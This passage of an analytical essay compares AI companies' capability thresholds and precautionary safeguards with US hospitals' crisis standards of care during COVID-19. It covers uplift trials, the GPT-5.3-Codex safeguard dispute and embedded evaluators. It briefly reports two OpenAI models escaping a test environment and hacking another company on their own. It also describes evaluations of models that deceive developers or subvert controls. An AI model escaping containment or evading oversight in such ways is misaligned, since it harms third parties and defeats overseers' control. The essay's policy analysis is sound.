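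Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, was far enough below this threshold to need only the company's baseline protections, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). But the model had improved on some tasks used as proxies for weapons work, and the company expected its successors to approach or cross the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after the launch to prepare the stricter ASL-3 protections for its next most advanced model, even if it had not established by then that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready early and expected to need practice running them.

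That model was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. It did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the proxy tasks, including some about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers also reported that it was different in kind from any model they had examined. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but did not establish that it had. It explained that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model gets closer to the threshold. It did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

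This was precautionary activation, in which a company applies its safeguards because it cannot rule out that the trigger has been met. Separate AI models, called classifiers, checked users' requests and Opus 4's answers and blocked a narrow range of dangerous material, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks and monitored use of the model. To protect the model's weights, it introduced more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave its secure systems and a rule that two people must authorize access. It reserved the right to remove the ASL-3 protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

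The word "precautionary" makes this sound slightly more optional than it was. Anthropic described its policy at the time as requiring stricter safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Under that wording, doubt was enough to require the safeguards. A company that must show its model is safe enough cannot delay safeguards just because the evidence is inconclusive.

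### The zone of ambiguity

Nine months later the evidence was still inconclusive. In a post on the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it had expected, and described biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick, easy tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but those results were ambiguous too, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

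Anthropic did not name the trial in that post, but a published experiment from the same period shows how this can happen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group had only the internet, and the other also had leading AI models, including Claude Opus 4, without safety classifiers.

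Only 4 of 77 people with AI models (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. They later calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did get further through most of the individual steps. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 times, a reduction, to 2.62 times.

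OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 before the eight weeks were over. The paper appeared in February 2026, so its findings described models that were already out of date. The researchers advised against using the results to estimate the worst case at the frontier.

A larger and faster trial would have narrowed the range, but it would not necessarily have settled the question. Even if it had shown beyond doubt that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, someone would still have had to decide whether that counts as significant assistance, because Anthropic's threshold does not specify how much assistance is significant. Only a more precisely worded threshold can reduce that uncertainty. Karnofsky's suggestion that a substantial chance might mean more than 10% would at least have given researchers a number to test against.

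### OpenAI's small steps and Google's alerts

OpenAI reached a similar position in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Earlier models had been close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several improvements that each looked minor could together take a model past it. In August it treated GPT-5's reasoning model the same way and explained the decision in almost the same words.

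The test results were too mixed to support a more definite conclusion. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on a test of virology troubleshooting, but all the models beat the average human score of 40%. On a test of correcting laboratory protocols, every model scored below the median expert. Experts who tried the system thought it could greatly speed up the work of people with laboratory experience, but they also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

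A hospital can shorten dialysis sessions a little at a time without ever taking a step that is obviously the start of crisis care. AI companies face a similar problem when each new model barely differs from the last. OpenAI's answer was to judge the accumulated change instead of the latest step, which seems right, because otherwise a company could release a long series of models without ever reaching its own threshold.

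Google tries to separate the warning from the trigger. Its critical capability levels are the triggers, and it sets lower "alert thresholds" that are meant to be reached before a model can get to a critical level unnoticed between assessments. In the 2013 toolkit's terms, an alert is an indicator with its own scripted response, which is to investigate.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off Google's biology alert in 2025. Google could not at first rule out that the model had reached the critical level, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. It then revised its framework to focus on expected real-world harm instead of capability alone. The newer Gemini 3 Pro set off the cyberattack alert but not the biology alert under the revised framework, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Yet Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than Deep Think on one biology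 benchmark and about as well on another. Google kept its biology safeguards as a precaution.

The change may have been justified, because a threshold based on likely harm is closer to what matters than a quiz score. But outsiders will find it difficult to tell a better-calibrated alarm from a less sensitive one. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now explicitly allows the response to an alert to include moving the alert threshold, provided the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. It also adds a lower tier of "tracked" levels for less severe risks, which gives the company a more graduated response. In July 2026 a Google DeepMind vice president told Axios that no model had reached the critical level in biology, and that the company would not launch a model at that level without appropriate safeguards (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*,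 2026).

### How far precaution can go

One reply is that a company does not need to know whether a model has crossed the threshold. It can activate the safeguards when there is serious doubt and continue testing. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote on X that it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without the safeguards, even though nobody could say for sure what the model enabled (Fortune, 2025). *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's decision to activate them as an example for other developers. The Institute of Medicine had also advised planners to accept some overreaction where a trigger is rare and delay could lead to deaths.

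This is a good argument as long as the response imposes little burden. To use invented figures, suppose that activating safeguards prevents 100 units of harm if the model is over the threshold and does no good otherwise. If the safeguards impose a burden of 5 units, they are worth activating whenever the chance that the model is over the threshold exceeds 5%. Experts whose estimates of that chance range from 10% to 60% can therefore all agree to activate them. If the burden is 40 units, the break-even point is 40%, which is within their range, so the experts have to settle whether the model is over the threshold, which they could not determine from the tests. The same reasoning applies to any burdensome response.

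The ASL-3 safeguards were relatively inexpensive. Anthropic reported that the classifiers added only moderate computing costs and blocked a narrow range of legitimate requests, and it could turn them off. Smaller companies may find even this level of protection expensive. Painter (2025) recalled in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* being told that a developer with 30 employees might have to stop all its other work to meet advanced security requirements. Painter directs policy at METR, which advises companies on these frameworks.

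Higher safety levels have requirements that are harder for every company to meet. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. If doubt alone triggered that requirement, a company would have to stop work on a model that might turn out to be well below the threshold. Stopping could still be right if the danger were great enough, but it is much harder to defend to investors, employees and customers than adding a set of classifiers.

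Hospitals have less room for precaution at the final stage. They can cancel surgery or borrow nurses early with moderate disruption, but if they begin ventilator triage when they only suspect a shortage, they may refuse treatment to someone they could have saved. *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19* describes a clinician who did not know that the state had just delivered several ventilators to the hospital. Someone pointed this out in time to prevent what the review calls "potentially tragic decisions".

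Activating safeguards as a precaution also makes it harder to persuade others to act. Anthropic had hoped to press other companies and governments for common measures when a model crossed one of its thresholds, but it says that its uncertainty about whether a model had done so gave it only a weak case. A government considering costly rules for a whole industry will ask whether the danger has arrived, and a company that acted as a precaution has to answer that it doesn't know. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, so it is unclear how much a definite finding would have changed.

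Once the safeguards are running, the company may also have less reason to pay for a slow and expensive trial to find out whether they were necessary, even though it would need that evidence to justify the next, costlier step.

Painter expected it to become steadily harder to argue that a model is safe because it fails certain tasks, since models keep passing them. He suggested that companies might need other triggers, such as data on how people use a model or reports of incidents. Such triggers could work for automated AI research, the case he had in mind, because a company can observe how much its own researchers rely on the model. They are much less suitable for biological weapons, where the first clear incident could be the catastrophe that the threshold exists to prevent.

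## The declaration: who says the trigger has been met

A hospital can run out of dialysis nurses without anyone declaring a crisis. The declaration is a decision for someone with the authority to make it, usually a governor or a state health official, who may act late, early or never. In the Institute of Medicine's 2009 model, the declaration brought legal protection and organized triage into effect. Without it, a detailed plan could go unused during the shortage its writers had planned for.

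When more patients need a resource than can have it, somebody has to choose among them even if officials withhold a declaration. A state can decide only whether that choice follows a plan. "You can't decide not to do triage," Matthew Wynia, a physician and bioethicist at the University of Colorado who helped rewrite that state's standards, told The Colorado Sun in the fall of 2021.

### What the states declared

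The fullest count is in *Crisis Standards of Care during COVID-19* (2022), from ASPR TRACIE, an information service that the federal health department runs for emergency planners. In spring 2022 its staff tried to establish what each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia had done. They collected declarations and press accounts of hospital conditions, then asked federal regional staff and state preparedness officials to check and add to the results. Representatives of 80% of the states validated the findings.

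| What happened | States |
|---|---|
| The state government declared crisis standards of care | 9 |
| Hospitals or a hospital association declared them without state action | 11 |
| The state issued executive orders that supported crisis measures, for example by changing licensing rules | 12 |
| The state gave healthcare providers specific legal relief | 12 |
| The state announced that crisis standards were in effect but did nothing further | 3 |
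| Crisis care apparently occurred, with no declaration and no specific action | 15 |

The numbers add up to more than 51 (the 50 states plus the District of Columbia) because some states appear in more than one row. Of the 51, 42 did not declare crisis standards, and at least 39 of those 42 had crisis conditions at some point. The lack of a declaration was therefore very poor evidence that a state's hospitals were coping.

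These figures are less precise than they look. ASPR TRACIE warned that its information might be incomplete or biased and might not all come from the responsible authority, and that it could not confirm crisis conditions in two states. It may also have counted a hospital as declaring crisis standards when the hospital had only said publicly that it was "operating in crisis conditions". This affects the count of 11 more than the count of nine.

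The figure of 39 includes any state that had crisis conditions "at times", so it does not mean that 39 governors should have made a statewide declaration. ASPR TRACIE treated the opening of alternate care sites, such as temporary hospitals, as a clear sign that a health system was overwhelmed. But *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19* reports that very few of these sites treated many patients, so a state may have opened one because it feared a shortage that had not yet come.

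The same National Academy of Medicine review counted only two states, Arizona and New Mexico. It was written earlier and included only formal declarations that allowed hospitals to triage ventilators and other intensive care resources under the state's plan. Wynia named the same two states in his interview, though by then hospitals in Alaska and Idaho were also using crisis standards. ASPR TRACIE counted later still and included broader declarations, many of them from the start of the pandemic. The two counts are therefore compatible. Nine is the better figure for how many states declared a crisis at all, and two for how many had authorized ventilator triage before the surge of late 2021.

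Even when a state had authorized crisis standards, it could be unclear whether its hospitals were using them. Arizona and New Mexico let each hospital decide whether to begin triage, and apparently none formally did. Wynia said that administrators there insisted they had never reached the point of triage, while doctors in the same hospitals told him that of course they had.

Some states made the opposite mistake and declared too soon. Many of the nine declarations came at the outset in 2020 with broad legal protections attached, and ASPR TRACIE judged that these may not have been warranted then or later. According to the National Academy of Medicine paper, some states or counties also declared a crisis before they had tried to transfer patients out of their fullest hospitals. Declaring early can weaken patients' legal position while normal care is still possible. It also means that the states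 that declared were not simply the ones hit worst.

### Why officials stayed silent

Wynia's explanation was mainly political. He thought governors dreaded having to tell a voter, "I decided not to put your grandmother on a ventilator." The decision therefore moves down the hierarchy to the doctor at the bedside, who cannot refuse it. He also blamed wishful thinking, which he heard when officials described already overrun hospitals as "fraying" or "on the edge."

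His account is plausible, and he had advised states and hospitals around the country. But it is one expert's view, and ASPR TRACIE described its own evidence of political pressure as anecdotal. His account does fit the model of when promises are kept, because the downside of declaring falls on one identifiable official, while critics struggle to prove that the official should have declared.

Officials also had practical reasons to hesitate. They were unsure what legal authority they had and who would be liable for the results. State plans generally assumed a blanket declaration, so a governor whose hospitals were short only of dialysis staff had no narrower declaration to make. Because shortages came and went, a hospital might leave crisis care before the state decided.

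Officials in the Seattle region were prepared to declare a crisis if the criteria were met, according to Laura Evans, who directed critical care at the University of Washington Medical Center. She was speaking in ASPR TRACIE's *Ethical Dilemmas During and Beyond COVID-19*, a discussion among clinicians. Politics was apparently not the obstacle, but nobody found a "bright line" showing that the criteria had been met. Staff made small changes, such as assessing patients slightly less often, and the hospital stopped accepting some of the transfers it would normally take.

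Evans said that Seattle never entered crisis standards "by any definition", and shortly afterward that everyone knew they were essentially in them. In the same discussion, Wynia argued that the refused transfers were crisis care by the Institute of Medicine's definition. If a hospital turns away patients only it can treat, some of them will do worse, so their care is no longer functionally equivalent to usual care. Evans and Wynia agreed about what the hospital had done but described it differently, which suggests that a braver governor would not have solved the problem on their own.

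Unclear thresholds and changing conditions explain why a state might declare late better than why it would never declare during two years of repeated surges. The 12 states that issued supporting executive orders knew that their hospitals were under strain, and they were willing to help as long as they did not have to declare crisis standards. A declaration might have added little in some of these states, but the 15 states that took no specific action are harder to excuse.

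When states did not declare a crisis, hospitals sometimes declared one themselves. Many state plans allowed this but did not tie it to any help from the state. ASPR TRACIE could not see what hospitals gained apart from public awareness, and warned that a hospital acting alone takes on substantial liability. It wants declarations to be statewide. Wynia had a better opinion of an Alaska hospital system that announced, with or without authorization, that it was overrun. The state agreed a few days later. The announcement may have hastened the state's decision, although one case cannot show that.

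Both groups of reviewers would reduce the role of the governor's announcement. ASPR TRACIE wants legal and regulatory relief to be available whenever hospitals are providing crisis care, whether or not the state has declared it. The National Academy of Medicine paper suggests that states consider agreeing on specific triggers that would automatically activate legal protections and clinical guidance. It also suggests that planners prepare tools for particular shortages, such as oxygen or dialysis. These proposals are sensible, but an automatic rule needs a trigger that people can recognize, and Seattle did not have one.

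### New York's unused guidelines

In 2015, New York's Task Force on Life and the Law, a state advisory body, published detailed guidelines for allocating ventilators in a pandemic. The state did not invoke them in spring 2020, when New York City had one of the worst outbreaks in the world.

This seems to conflict with Becker's Hospital Review, which reported at the time that the state had not defined any crisis standards. The writer may not have known about the guidelines, or may have meant that rules for one machine don't amount to a plan for a whole hospital. Either explanation would fit Wynia's observation elsewhere that many hospitals had written guidance their staff had never heard of.

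Vikramjit Mukherjee, who ran the medical intensive care unit at Bellevue Hospital in Manhattan, described something in between. He told ASPR TRACIE that there was "no playbook", but that doctors had triage guidelines in mind. Bellevue planned a triage team of intensive care doctors who were not treating the patients concerned, in case it had to allocate resources formally, which it apparently never did.

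A rule can go unused because the shortage never arrived, because hospitals averted it, or because it arrived and no one declared it. A hypothetical hospital shows why these cases are hard to tell apart afterward. It normally has 100 ventilators and can find 50 more in an emergency.

| What happened | Patients who would normally get a ventilator | Ventilators available | Ventilators in use | Ventilators free |
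|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shortage never arrived | 80 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| The hospital averted it | 130 | 150 | 130 | 20 |
| It arrived and nobody declared it | 170 | 150 | 130 | 20 |

In the last row, doctors who fear a shortage do not offer a ventilator to 40 patients who would normally get one. The equipment records then look the same as they would if the hospital had averted the shortage. They show 20 free ventilators, which the doctors could have used if they had known.

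Equipment records can show whether demand ever exceeded normal capacity if doctors were treating patients as usual. To find an undeclared shortage, researchers have to look at the people who did not get a ventilator. They could compare equally ill patients and check whether doctors offered ventilation less often as the wards filled up. They could also examine refused transfers, the number of patients per nurse and the length of dialysis sessions, and interview staff in confidence. The National Academy of Medicine paper includes confidential accounts from doctors who had withheld ventilators in this way, although no hospital had openly triaged them.

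Death rates are weaker evidence. That paper cites research that found higher mortality in hospitals during COVID-19 surges, but overstretched nurses could cause that even if nobody withheld treatment. The figures can also mislead the doctors who use them. Some of the very high early death rates among older patients may have been partly due to doctors withholding treatment, and those rates would then have made withholding it seem reasonable.

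For New York, the answer probably differs by resource. Mukherjee said that ventilators turned out to be "the least of our worries". Hospitals there were opening improvised intensive care units every day, so they probably averted a ventilator shortage by expanding. Staffing was the main problem, and the need for dialysis was out of proportion to supplies. For staff and dialysis, a crisis does seem to have arrived without a declaration, and Wynia listed New York among the states where doctors were deciding who got what. Neither man gave figures, so the evidence is only their testimony. But if they are right, invoking the 2015 guidelines would have done little good, because those guidelines ranked patients for ventilators, which had not run out.

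### Who decides at an AI company

People can misread an AI company's silence in the same way. If a company has not declared that a model reached a threshold, the model may be well below the threshold, or the company may have found a reason not to say so. Hundreds of hospital staff see a shortage for themselves, but the evidence about an AI model consists largely of tests that the company designs, runs and summarizes.

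Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on the Safety Advisory Group's advice, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group's participation. The person who decides whether the trigger has been met is therefore also accountable for the company's revenue, much as a governor is accountable to voters.

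Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, acknowledged that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities," as quoted in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. He did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

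A disagreement of this kind became public in February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity, the first launch to get that designation. A model is High in this area if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High capability in cybersecurity, but could not rule it out and so applied the safeguards as a precaution. The model was the first to pass the marks OpenAI had set on all three of its hacking benchmarks. On one of them, a set of simulated networks, it completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less guarded, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for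 cybersecurity" in a post on X quoted by Fortune (2026).

The dispute was about what the rating required, not whether it was correct. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misalignment before the company widely uses a model rated High in cybersecurity in-house. These safeguards are meant to stop the model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging their work or otherwise acting against their intentions. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had released the model without them and so had broken a new California law that requires large AI companies to follow their own published frameworks.

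OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model had both a High rating and long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, and it was confident that it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

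The framework's list of required safeguards does not mention autonomy, which favors the Midas Project's reading. But the description of the risk next to it says that a model able to get around OpenAI's controls is dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and this supports OpenAI. OpenAI's reading also makes practical sense, because a model that can hack but cannot pursue a goal for long is less able to carry out sabotage. Even so, someone who read only the list of requirements would have expected the safeguards.

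OpenAI's handling of uncertainty is harder to defend. It could not rule out dangerous hacking ability, so it applied safeguards. For long-range autonomy, it had no robust test and relied on substitutes, but it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply safeguards.

The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI said the results from the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. But an outside security company found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not adequately protect against the risks of internal use.

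Nobody with authority over both sides has settled the question. The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Gallagher, who presents the Midas Project's case, points out that no independent body exists to resolve such disputes before a model ships. She is writing for one of the parties, but OpenAI's own procedure supports her claim, since the company makes every decision in it.

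The argument reopened in July, after two newer OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, reportedly operating on their own for days. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the Midas Project's founder asking where the safeguards were now that long-range autonomy was evident. The incident shows how quickly a judgment that no safeguards are needed can become outdated as a company develops newer models, but it does not prove that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, which was not one of the models involved.

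Several experts also thought that the models had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. OpenAI did not say whether they had, but promised a technical report after a review. In August, however, the company volunteered in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that preliminary evidence suggested an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the threshold. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* another complaint from the Midas Project, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing.

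### Evaluators inside the company

Outside critics could base their arguments about GPT-5.3-Codex only on what OpenAI chose to publish. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving some independent evaluators more access. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff members would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

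In September, Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the program that followed on November 16 with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

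Two of the four have described fairly specific jobs. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them during training, testing and internal use, and whether anyone could detect this from the models' reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project to examine how well OpenAI's own tests capture behavior such as deception.

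Apollo Research also obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, a right it regards as essential. This may matter as much as the right to publish findings. If evaluators report no problem but cannot say which systems they were unable to examine, readers will probably assume there was no problem to find. Hospital administrators who said they had never needed triage left the public with a similar impression.

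Many safety researchers were disappointed and said the program fell far short of what Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) was glad that OpenAI was voluntarily letting in credible groups, but agreed that this was not employee-level access.

Evaluators like these could have improved the argument in February. Apollo's work covers internal use, where the disputed safeguards were supposed to apply, so its staff could perhaps have said how long the model actually worked unsupervised and how it was monitored. But neither Apollo nor Transluce has the job of deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. They are roughly like the hospital associations that announced a crisis when their state would not. The associations could tell the public what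 was happening, but they could not trigger the legal protection that came with a state declaration.

Evaluators also have less time than the hospital associations had, because a company may release its next model within months. If OpenAI asks evaluators to delay their report and they agree, the report could describe a model the company has already replaced.

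## What hospitals did when crisis rules came into force

The few places that declared crisis standards are the best test of whether a written triage protocol guides care once it applies. Almost none of them used such a protocol to rank patients. ASPR TRACIE concluded that triage of critical care was "never systematically required" during the pandemic. The clearest exception is a hospital in Anchorage, Alaska, where a triage team helped choose among patients for dialysis in September 2021.

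### Arizona and New Mexico

Arizona activated its crisis standards on June 29, 2020. Hospitals had asked for this three days earlier, according to Axios' *Arizona announces coronavirus triage plan amid surging cases* (2020), and more than 1,100 people had signed a petition from medical providers in favor of it.

Arizona had a new triage protocol ready, partly for legal reasons. In April the governor had ordered immunity from civil liability for triage decisions that relied on a state-approved protocol, but the state's existing plan was too general to apply. Eight physician-ethicists from seven health systems wrote a common protocol to supplement it. *Arizona Hospitals and Health Systems' Statewide Collaboration Producing a Triage Protocol* (Mayer, Beyda and Johnston, 2021) describes how hospitals that normally compete all accepted the new protocol. The hospitals also agreed that none of them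 would have to triage unless the whole state was overwhelmed.

To keep that agreement, they needed a way to move patients. The state set up the Surge Line, a 24-hour telephone service that found beds across Arizona for COVID-19 patients. The governor ordered hospitals to take part and insurers to cover the transfers at in-network rates. By February 2021 the line had moved more than 3,700 patients. Mayer and colleagues report that Arizona came through its surges of July 2020 and January 2021 without triage, and they think the shared approach helped. They do not say when the activation ended.

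They also helped to create the arrangements they were praising, and Arizona doctors told Wynia that they had rationed care informally. But early figures support the claim that nobody needed to rank patients for ventilators at first. Roy (2020) reported in *Officials: Arizona hospitals still have capacity* that ten days after the activation, hospitals were using 52% of the state's ventilators and 89% of its intensive care beds. Banner Health, a hospital system, said that it still had room and was not triaging. The state's health director had described the activation as proactive, and it gave hospitals permission to change care before most of them had to.

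New Mexico authorized crisis standards in late 2020. The state has few hospital beds for its population, and planners had concluded from a 2018 pandemic exercise that they needed better patient transport and more surge capacity. Chris Emory of the state health department told the National Academies workshop that large hospitals in Albuquerque and four other cities kept in regular touch with smaller ones around them, and that one call center served the whole state. He said some hospitals expanded to 150% of their licensed capacity.

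By October 2021 that was no longer enough. With its hospitals close to saturation, New Mexico declared crisis standards to give staff more legal protection and let them work outside their usual roles. It also allowed individual hospitals to declare a crisis. Emory did not describe anyone using the protocol to rank patients. *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19* found no hospital in the country that had openly triaged ventilators by August 2021.

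### The exception in Alaska

On September 11, 2021, three doctors told the chief of staff at Providence Alaska Medical Center, the state's largest hospital, that they had started rationing care. The hospital called on its triage team for the first time that day, according to KTOO's *How Alaska’s largest hospital reached its tipping point*. Four patients needed continuous dialysis, but the hospital had enough staff and equipment to treat only two. In intensive care, where a complex patient on a ventilator would normally have a dedicated nurse, nurses were looking after three patients at a time.

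The triage team used a formula that favored the patients most likely to recover and took no account of vaccination. The chief of staff, Kristen Solana Walkinshaw, said at a briefing that one of the two patients who went without continuous dialysis had died and the other was in palliative care (Anchorage Daily News, *Alaska reports five new COVID-19 deaths and 2000 infections*, 2021). The team also had to decide which patient to intubate and put on a ventilator. Although the stated reason was a shortage of intensive care beds, this is the closest thing to open ventilator triage in the accounts from the declaring states.

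Some choices involved patients who were not yet in the hospital. One night, doctors at Providence had one intensive care bed left. Several patients in the hospital needed it, and so did someone in a remote community who had to be flown in for emergency surgery. The doctors thought they had a better chance of saving a patient in the emergency room, so they gave that patient the bed. The patient who had to wait died, according to The Press Democrat's *In Alaska’s COVID crisis, doctors must decide who lives and who dies*. It is unclear whether the doctors used the formula.

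The evidence for formal triage at Providence is reasonably good but limited. Solana Walkinshaw was speaking publicly about deaths at her own hospital, which she had little reason to exaggerate. But neither KTOO nor the Anchorage Daily News gives the four dialysis patients' scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether the formula changed the doctors' decision or matched what they would have decided anyway. The two outlets also don't report whether the doctors considered splitting the treatment time among all four patients, as the clinician in Minnesota had planned to do.

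Providence's medical staff announced the move to crisis care in an open letter on September 14. A spokesman for the doctors acknowledged that the decision to declare it was subjective, according to Alaska Public Media's *As Providence moves to crisis care, other Alaska hospitals feel growing strain* (2021). On September 20, Solana Walkinshaw expected crisis care to last at least two more weeks. On October 2, the state activated protocols that allowed 20 facilities to ration care if necessary, as MPR News reported in *Alaska allows hospitals to ration care amid COVID spike* (2021). Three of those facilities, including Providence, had already announced their own emergency protocols.

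The state's permission does not mean that 20 triage teams were active. Even at Providence, the team's job was to help when several patients needed the same limited resource, and it did not review most patients' cases. A handful of decisions at one hospital is not systematic triage, so ASPR TRACIE's conclusion still holds.

### Idaho and Montana

Idaho activated crisis standards for the north of the state on September 7, 2021. Butler and colleagues included four Idaho clinicians in their interviews during the pandemic's second year. One said their hospital "never activated our triage committee". When a bed opened, it went to whoever came first or was lucky enough to have their phone call answered first.

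An Idaho clinician who had worked on the guidelines said they were supposed to spread the distress of these decisions among more people, but the distress fell on the staff treating the patients. When epinephrine, a drug used in resuscitation, ran short, staff had no guidance and attempted resuscitation on everyone who wanted it, whatever their chances. One clinician doubted that the crisis standards would carry much weight in a lawsuit.

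Four people are too few to represent Idaho, and other hospitals there may have done more. But a clinician is likely to know whether their own hospital's triage committee ever met. At that hospital, Idaho's declaration, which most states lacked, seems to have made little difference to bedside care.

Hospitals in Montana also adopted "crisis standards of care or something similar", according to The Catholic Sun's *‘Crisis standards of care’ help hospitals address volume of COVID-19 cases*. The phrase is too vague to show whether those hospitals ranked patients by a protocol.

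### Rationing at the bedside

In most places, doctors and nurses limited care case by case without a declared rule, which is known as bedside rationing. The most detailed evidence comes from *US Clinicians’ Experiences and Perspectives on Resource Limitation and Patient Care* (Butler, Wong and colleagues, 2020), which is based on interviews with 61 clinicians from 15 states in April and May 2020. None reported that their institution had moved to crisis care, but many described shortages, particularly of dialysis, that harmed care.

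Some kidney specialists delayed dialysis until it became an emergency or cut sessions to two hours. "Everybody gets a little bit of bad care," one said. Others used peritoneal dialysis, which filters the blood through the lining of the abdomen, in patients they would normally have considered poor candidates for it. These measures stretched the supply and usually let doctors avoid refusing a patient outright.

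Sometimes stretching resources was not enough, and staff had to choose among patients. At one West Coast hospital, doctors could dialyze only one patient out of three, so the chief medical officer joined them on their rounds and chose who would get dialysis. The clinician who described this called the choices "pretty arbitrary". A doctor in the Northeast had several patients in their sixties with similar illnesses and test results, and chose among them by how short of oxygen they were, their age and their other conditions. Triage protocols use some of the same factors, but this doctor had to weigh them alone and worried about becoming an "angel of death".

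Many of these clinicians did not regard their decisions as rationing. One said that deciding a particular patient is not going to make it is practicing medicine, but applying criteria written by a committee crosses a line. This helps explain why hospitals left their protocols unused. A written rule makes the choice easier to inspect, and so easier to criticize in a newspaper or a courtroom. Leaving the choice to clinical judgment protects the hospital from some of that criticism, but patients may never learn that a shortage affected their care. One doctor who suggested forgoing dialysis chose not to tell the patient's family about the shortage.

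The interviews are good evidence that bedside rationing happened and of how doctors thought about it, but they cannot show how common it was or how many people died because of it. The researchers recruited partly through colleagues' referrals, and most participants worked at large academic hospitals.

The protocols were also hard to use. *Hospital Planning for Contingency and Crisis Conditions* (Hick, Hanfling and Wynia, 2022) reports that triage teams often involved too many people to give a timely answer, and that clinicians felt the teams were designed for ventilators when the shortage was of something else. Ranking patients may also be the wrong response when staff can divide the resource. Mukherjee said at the National Academies workshop that it makes more sense to give 100 patients half their usual dialysis than to give 50 patients all of it.

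### Deaths in crowded hospitals

*Association Between Caseload Surge and COVID-19 Survival in 558 U.S. Hospitals* (Kadri, Sun and colleagues, 2021) is the largest early study of how crowding affected survival. It uses the records of 144,116 adults admitted with COVID-19 between March and August 2020. For each hospital and month, the researchers calculated a surge index, which compares the hospital's number of COVID-19 patients, weighted by how ill they were, with its number of beds before the pandemic. They then ranked the index values and adjusted for differences in patients' risk.

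The table shows the odds that a patient died in the hospital or went to hospice care, relative to the odds for patients in hospitals whose surge index was in the lower half that month.

| Surge index percentile | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50th to 75th | 1.11 | 1.01 to 1.23 |
| 75th to 90th | 1.24 | 1.12 to 1.38 |
| 90th to 95th | 1.42 | 1.27 to 1.60 |
| 95th to 99th | 1.59 | 1.41 to 1.80 |
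| Above 99th | 2.00 | 1.69 to 2.38 |

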